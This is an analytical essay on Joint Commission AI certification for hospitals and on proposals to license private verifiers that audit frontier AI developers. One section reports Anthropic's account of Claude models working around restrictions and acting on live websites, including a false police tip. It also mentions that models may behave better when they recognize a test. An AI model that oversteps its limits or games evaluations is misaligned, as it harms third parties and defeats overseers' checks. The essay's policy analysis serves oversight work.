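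The certification has five areas: governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring and validating performance; and transparency, education and training. Blinded reporting of safety events, one of the seven elements of the guidance, is not among the headings. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* says any health care organization may apply, accredited or not, but Healthcare Innovation describes the program as for American hospitals and health systems.

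Ken Grubbs, who runs accreditation and certification at the Commission, told Healthcare Dive that an organization needs a governance structure, protection against unauthorized access to data, a registry of the AI products it uses, a record of changes to them, and continuing checks on quality and safety. Each organization decides which of its tools need oversight. Grubbs's colleague William Walders suggested that a CT scanner with AI probably needs it, while a washing machine doesn't.

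The Commission certifies the organization rather than its AI. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the program doesn't evaluate individual products or whether a particular use is appropriate. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certification (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). The certification is evidence about how the group manages AI, but it doesn't establish that any particular model it uses is accurate.

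Hospitals can stay accredited without following the guidance or obtaining the certification. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe the guidance as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. In practice, the main accreditation requirement that covers AI is the duty to investigate sentinel events, which applies whether or not software contributed to the harm.

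URAC, another private health care accreditor, accredits AI developers as well as organizations that use AI. An accreditor that examines the developer can ask how it trained a model, tested it and approved an update. In its certification, the Commission can learn these things only from the information the hospital was able to get from its vendor.

### A death after a failed alert

In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman is recovering from bowel surgery. Her hospital uses a vendor's model that monitors patients' vital signs and test results and alerts the nurses when someone is getting worse. The vendor updated it two weeks ago. Overnight she develops an infection, her heart rate climbs and her blood pressure falls, but the model sends no alert. Her nurse, who is looking after several other patients, doesn't notice the trend. She dies the next day.

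This is probably a sentinel event, mainly because nobody responded for hours, and also because infections after surgery are often treatable. The hospital could still argue that she died from the natural course of her infection. The Commission already receives reports of similar events, including 126 delays in treatment in 2024, 59 of which involved a slow response or a failure to recognize a change in the patient's condition. The policy requires a full analysis even if the hospital isn't sure that the event qualifies.

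From 2027 the death would fit event 28, harm from unrecognized clinical deterioration, if it was largely preventable. The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum's *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026) includes in this event cases where monitoring showed that a patient was getting worse and nobody acted. Event 9, harm from a medical device that functions other than as intended, is less certain, because it excludes a device that worked as designed but had the wrong effect because of other circumstances. Event 9 might apply if the update broke the model, but it might not if the model misses one deteriorating patient in five, as its designers knew, since the model may then have worked as intended.

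The hospital can learn a lot without seeing inside the model. It can check whether the vital signs reached the software, what risk score it gave, whether that score crossed the alert threshold and whether an alert went to the wrong phone. If it has a record of changes, it can see whether the failure followed an update. It may also find that nurses were checking patients less because they trusted the alerts.

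The hospital probably can't discover why the model gave a dangerously ill patient a low score. The vendor would have to rerun the old and new versions on her data, and perhaps examine how it trained them. The guidance recommends a right to audit vendors, but only to check that they comply with agreements on the use of data. A hospital that wants a vendor's help investigating a model should put that in the contract before a patient dies, because 45 business days leaves little time to negotiate it afterward.

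The root cause analysis can still lead the hospital to bring back scheduled checks, lower the alert threshold or switch the tool off. Those steps would protect its own patients but not patients at other hospitals using the same update, who depend on the vendor warning its customers or on someone sharing a report.

Suppose that the nurse notices the falling blood pressure in time, calls a doctor, and the patient recovers without serious harm. The model has failed in the same way, but this is no longer a sentinel event, and it won't be one in 2027 either, because event 28 requires serious harm. Under the guidance, the hospital should still record the failure and consider sharing it, but the nurse may not think of it as an AI failure, because all she did was notice a sick patient and call for help. If she notices later and the patient needs intensive care to survive, the harm may count as severe,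 and the hospital would again have to investigate.

### Small hospitals, weak testing and CHAI's role

The most practical objection to the guidance is that small hospitals can't do everything it recommends. Grubbs and Walders say they had small hospitals in mind. The Commission considered being more specific about who should sit on a governance committee, but decided against it because a small hospital's chief operating officer may also do maintenance. The guidance lets hospitals use existing safety committees and rely partly on monitoring by vendors.

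That reduces the paperwork, but small hospitals also have too few patients to test a model properly. Suppose 20 patients deteriorate in a year and the model catches 16 of them, or 80 percent. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. No governance structure can fix that, so small hospitals would have to pool their data or depend on someone else's tests.

Larger hospitals have gaps as well. According to figures cited in a Viewpoint in JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, 61 percent of hospitals validated their predictive models on local data and 44 percent tested them for bias. It is fair to criticize the guidance for assuming work that many hospitals don't do, and fair to defend it because those hospitals need guidance. But a voluntary certification will probably appeal first to hospitals that already test their models.

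Some critics also see CHAI as an industry gatekeeper, because it works with technology companies while helping to define responsible use of their products. There is some support for this view. The guidance recommends CHAI's form for describing a model and refers to CHAI's planned registry, and CHAI's playbooks provide the framework for the Commission's certification. But CHAI also works with hospitals and patient groups, the guidance names other ways to report, and no hospital needs CHAI's approval to buy or use an AI tool. CHAI influences what hospitals regard as good practice, but it isn't a gatekeeper while the certification remains optional. It would become one if the Commission made CHAI's playbooks a condition of accreditation.

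## The argument for accrediting AI developers on the hospital model

The Joint Commission's AI certification covers organizations that use AI. Under several proposals, government would license private bodies to check frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the proposals call these bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). The arrangement resembles the one between Medicare's administrators and hospital accreditors, more closely in some proposals than in others.

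### Who proposes what

Accreditation for AI had early support in health care. In 2021 Joachim Roski and colleagues proposed in *Enhancing trust in AI through industry self-governance* that the health industry agree on standards for AI and use certification or accreditation to verify that companies follow them.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed a more general version called regulatory markets. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes it as requiring developers to buy oversight from private regulators, which governments would license and hold accountable for safety.

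Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposed a voluntary system in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. A state would license private bodies to publish safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. Certified developers would be protected from all tort liability in that state, meaning lawsuits over harm they caused, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes narrower protection that applies only when customers misuse a developer's models.

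Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that turned the idea into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which government sets the safety outcomes and competing independent verification organizations (IVOs) test whether AI systems meet them. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over a model, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Supporters of a related idea, frontier AI auditing, want private auditors to have deep access to developers' non-public information to check their safety claims and practices.

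Most of these advocates draw on precedents other than hospitals. Ball compares private governance to bank supervision, while Fathom points to financial auditing and product testing. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) cites aircraft, drug trials and company accounts. The advocates propose schemes that share the Joint Commission's structure, but they don't base their case on its record.

### Laws, bills and the White House accord

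Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law enacted in spring 2026 that lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. Virginia ordered a study of the model. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have given a liability shield to developers that met the standards of a state-accredited private body, but it failed in the 2026 session.

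The main bill in Congress has been the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a discussion draft released in June. The draft required every large frontier developer to hire a licensed IVO, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Under the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would instead hire an outside auditor every year to check that they followed their own published safety framework. IVOs would assess whether the safeguards of "very large" developers were adequate. Very large developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

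Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other serious federal proposals. None of the three was law as of December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act rely on IVOs, while the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

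Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

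The case for giving private verifiers a permanent role depends on five premises. Hospitals provide evidence on each, though some of it counts against the proposals.

### Premise 1: private experts keep standards current better than an agency

Ball's best example is the reasoning model. Policymakers had often decided which models to regulate by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers then found that further training with reinforcement learning could greatly improve an existing model, and many of the thresholds would not have covered the improved models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Under the July bill, an IVO would have to explain how its methods would keep up with the technology, and would lose its license if they became obsolete.

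The hospital record modestly supports this premise. The Joint Commission and its partner published AI guidance about three months after announcing their partnership, whereas CMS took 28 months to finalize its proposed rule on accreditors. But nonbinding guidance is much easier to write than a binding rule. The Commission also let its hospital requirements build up to more than 1,500 before cutting them by half, so private bodies can be slow to remove old rules too.

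Even if private experts choose better tests, that doesn't mean they should decide how much danger is acceptable. Under the July bill, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A verifier applying this test might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a deadly cyberattack, and expertise in testing models isn't enough to make that judgment. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations asked for government to set binding standards and for independent audits to be mandatory. That is closer to the Medicare arrangement, in which the federal conditions are the minimum.

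### Premise 2: government can offer a benefit that draws developers in

Hospitals seek accreditation because Medicare requires an inspection, and a private inspection usually comes sooner than a government one. The AI proposals offer developers different reasons to take part.

| Arrangement | What a participant gains | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare deemed status | A private route to Medicare payment | It needs a state inspection or loses Medicare income |
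| Ball's plan and SB 813 | Protection from some or all tort claims | It keeps its present legal risk |
| Connecticut's pilot | Help defending itself in court | It keeps its present legal risk |
| July FRONTIER Act | No special benefit needed | It breaks federal law |
| MONITOR Act | Approval to release a model | It can't release the model |

The value of a liability shield depends on the lawsuits it prevents. Ball regards tort law as one of the most severe threats to AI innovation, and if he is right, developers would badly want the shield. But one state's shield wouldn't stop suits under another state's law, and a developer that expected to win its cases would have little reason to accept an auditor. Ball describes the scheme as "all upside" for developers because they can leave at any time, but this also means that a developer can leave when an auditor finds a problem that is expensive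 to fix.

The shield may also leave people harmed by a certified model unable to recover damages, and it gives the developer less to lose from hazards that the auditor overlooked. Ball replies that liability can discourage safety work too, because a company that investigates an obscure danger will find it harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it. Connecticut's approach avoids some of this problem by leaving the final judgment to a court, but developers have less reason to join if certification may not sway the judge.

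The premise is unnecessary if the law requires audits. Fathom accepts this for catastrophic risks. Of the current bills, the MONITOR Act comes closest to Medicare's leverage, since a company that can't release its models can't earn money from them. One difference is that a hospital that dislikes every private accreditor can ask for a state inspection instead.

### Premise 3: there are agreed standards that an inspector can check

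Hospital surveyors can look for recognized failures such as expired drugs, but AI evaluators often have to decide first what counts as a failure. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that in every project she helps clients define good performance. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, calls the field "the Wild West" and says that there are no hard standards for how much testing is enough.

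Part of the difficulty is technical. A model can give different answers to the same question, so passing a test once proves little. Agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, are even harder to test because a mistake may depend on a particular sequence of earlier steps. The software around a model also matters. Summarizing OpenAI's advice on outside evaluations, Fathom compares testing the model alone to crash-testing an engine instead of a car. Ball says developers update their models almost weekly, so an annual audit might cover one version out of dozens.

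Supporters can fairly reply that hospital standards also took decades to develop, and that auditors can already inspect some parts of AI development. An auditor can establish who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), whether the developer ran the tests it promised before a release, and whether anyone reviews the logs of what agents do. The July bill's annual compliance audits would cover checks like these.

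But these checks share a weakness with hospital accreditation. A developer can follow its safety framework perfectly even if the framework is inadequate, much as accreditors scored well on CMS's administrative measures while missing serious deficiencies. Fathom therefore wants IVOs to test the models themselves. Such tests are more useful than checking whether a developer follows its framework, but for now they have fewer agreed standards. A model that can recognize a test might also behave better during it, just as hospitals perform slightly better while surveyors are in the building.

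### Premise 4: government can check the checkers

CMS could estimate how often accreditors missed serious problems because there were thousands of hospitals. There are very few frontier developers. Suppose that IVOs assess six companies once a year and that government repeats 7 percent of the assessments, close to the rate at which states rechecked the Joint Commission's hospitals in 2019:

6 × 0.07 = 0.42 checks a year

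That is one check every 2.4 years. At that rate, it would take about 210 years to match the 88 validation surveys that the Commission's hospitals received in 2019.

Checking all six companies every year would help, but it wouldn't produce a useful error rate. If government found that verifiers had missed something serious at two of the six, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent. Dividing the companies evenly among three verifiers would leave only two results for each verifier. Government also can't wait to see which verifier's clients cause disasters, because the scheme is meant to prevent the first one.

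Government staff would therefore have to examine each assessment closely instead of sampling. They could observe the work, rerun the most important tests and read the full records. They could also test each IVO many times, without needing more developers, by giving it models with known hidden flaws and checking whether it finds them.

All of this requires an office with expert staff and access to the models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the July bill on this point. Requiring such an office also partly conflicts with the first premise, because a government able to judge every assessment has much of the expertise that IVOs were meant to supply. The SAFE AI Act goes further and has government do the evaluating itself. Licensing could still save work if checking an assessment takes far fewer people than producing one, but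 nobody has shown that for frontier models.

Government must also be willing to act on what it finds. The July bill would require it to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. In Ball's plan, every client of a disgraced verifier loses its liability shield, including those that did nothing wrong. Ball sees this as a reason for developers to avoid lax verifiers, but it also gives officials a reason to hesitate, especially if one verifier covers half the industry. CMS went more than a decade without refusing an accreditor's renewal, even though the stakes for any one decision were lower.

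### Premise 5: accreditors can stay independent of those who pay them

The AI Frontiers essay objects mainly to letting developers choose and pay their verifiers. An IVO that wants business has a reason to be lenient, as a hospital accreditor does, but the pressure on an IVO would be much stronger. The Joint Commission has so many hospital clients that it could lose one with little effect. If three IVOs shared six developers equally, an IVO would lose half its clients if one developer left.

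IVO advocates answer that licensing changes the incentives. Under the July bill, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding and audit its own staff for conflicts of interest. It would lose its license if it stopped being independent. Fathom also argues that competing verifiers would all have to meet one public standard, so they could compete on their methods but not on leniency. This answer is reasonable if government can tell which verifiers are lax, which depends on the oversight described above. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification.

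The essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay the claims, so it has reason to inspect carefully and to charge more for dangerous practices. An IVO that makes the same mistake may lose its license only if someone discovers the mistake.

Insurance works less well for the largest risks. A company is judgment-proof when it could cause far more damage than it could pay for. Trout (2025) considers this distortion, among others, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, and finds that insurers reduced harm in some cases and failed to in others. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are skeptical of relying on either liability or insurance. Insurers also lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are, and many are pulling back, according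 to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS. CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, like the one for nuclear power. A backstop might make insurance available, but it would also give insurers less reason to worry about catastrophic losses.

A simpler remedy is for developers to pay into a common fund, which a public body would use to pay verifiers it assigns. According to Fathom, Anthropic's policy framework includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Pooled funding wouldn't make verifiers competent, and the body that assigned them could play favorites. But it would remove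 the direct conflict of interest that hospital accreditation has had for 60 years, and it would be easy to administer with six developers. Under the White House accord, by contrast, each company hires its own auditor.

### Sentinel events and a false police tip

Verifiers also need to learn from failures between audits. Anthropic's October 2026 account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, offers a test of whether the sentinel event process would help. Anthropic reported that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two months it took to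 detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

This case would fall outside the hospital definition, because nobody died or suffered serious harm. Yet if the tip had named a real person and detectives had believed it, the same behavior would have had much worse consequences. A reporting rule for AI should therefore depend partly on what the model did, such as acting on someone else's system without permission.

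The July FRONTIER Act takes a step in that direction. It counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt. But the bill applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, so the police tip might not count.

The hospital deadline of 45 business days can run from discovery, so it wouldn't have helped much either if most of the two months passed before Anthropic noticed. Hospitals usually know when a patient has died, but a developer may have to search enormous logs to discover that a model filled in a web form. Developers therefore need a duty to monitor as well as to report, and reporting should include promptly telling whoever owns the affected system.

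Root cause analysis transfers better. Investigators would ask why a test could reach live websites, why the restriction failed and why nobody noticed the action sooner. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Hospital investigators prefer this kind of change to the system over retraining staff. Other developers running similar tests could learn from the change if they hear about it.

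Voluntary reporting probably won't ensure that they do, given how few hospitals report sentinel events to the Joint Commission. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House task force overseeing the accord told AI companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". CSIS proposes a federal incident database modeled on aviation's safety reporting system. The database would also give insurers some of the loss data they lack.

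### Deployers are a better fit

Hospitals, banks and other organizations that deploy AI resemble accredited hospitals much more closely than frontier developers do, mainly because there are so many of them. If 3,000 hospitals had their use of AI inspected every year, government could check a 7 percent sample, or 210 inspections, which is enough to calculate a meaningful error rate. No inspector would depend on a single client, and officials could withdraw an inspector's license without disrupting the whole industry.

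It is also easier to say what a deployer should do. Chowdhury points out that the same product needs different tests for children and for adults, and a deployer knows who its users are. An inspector can ask whether a hospital tested a model on its own patients, whether staff know when to overrule it, and whether someone can switch it off. Many deployers want this help. The companies Fathom interviewed said they needed independent assurance but had no reliable way to find it or judge its quality.

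Accrediting deployers doesn't replace checks on developers, because a hospital usually can't find out why a vendor's model failed. Inspectors of deployers would need a way to report failures to whoever oversees the developer, and the developer would need a duty to respond.
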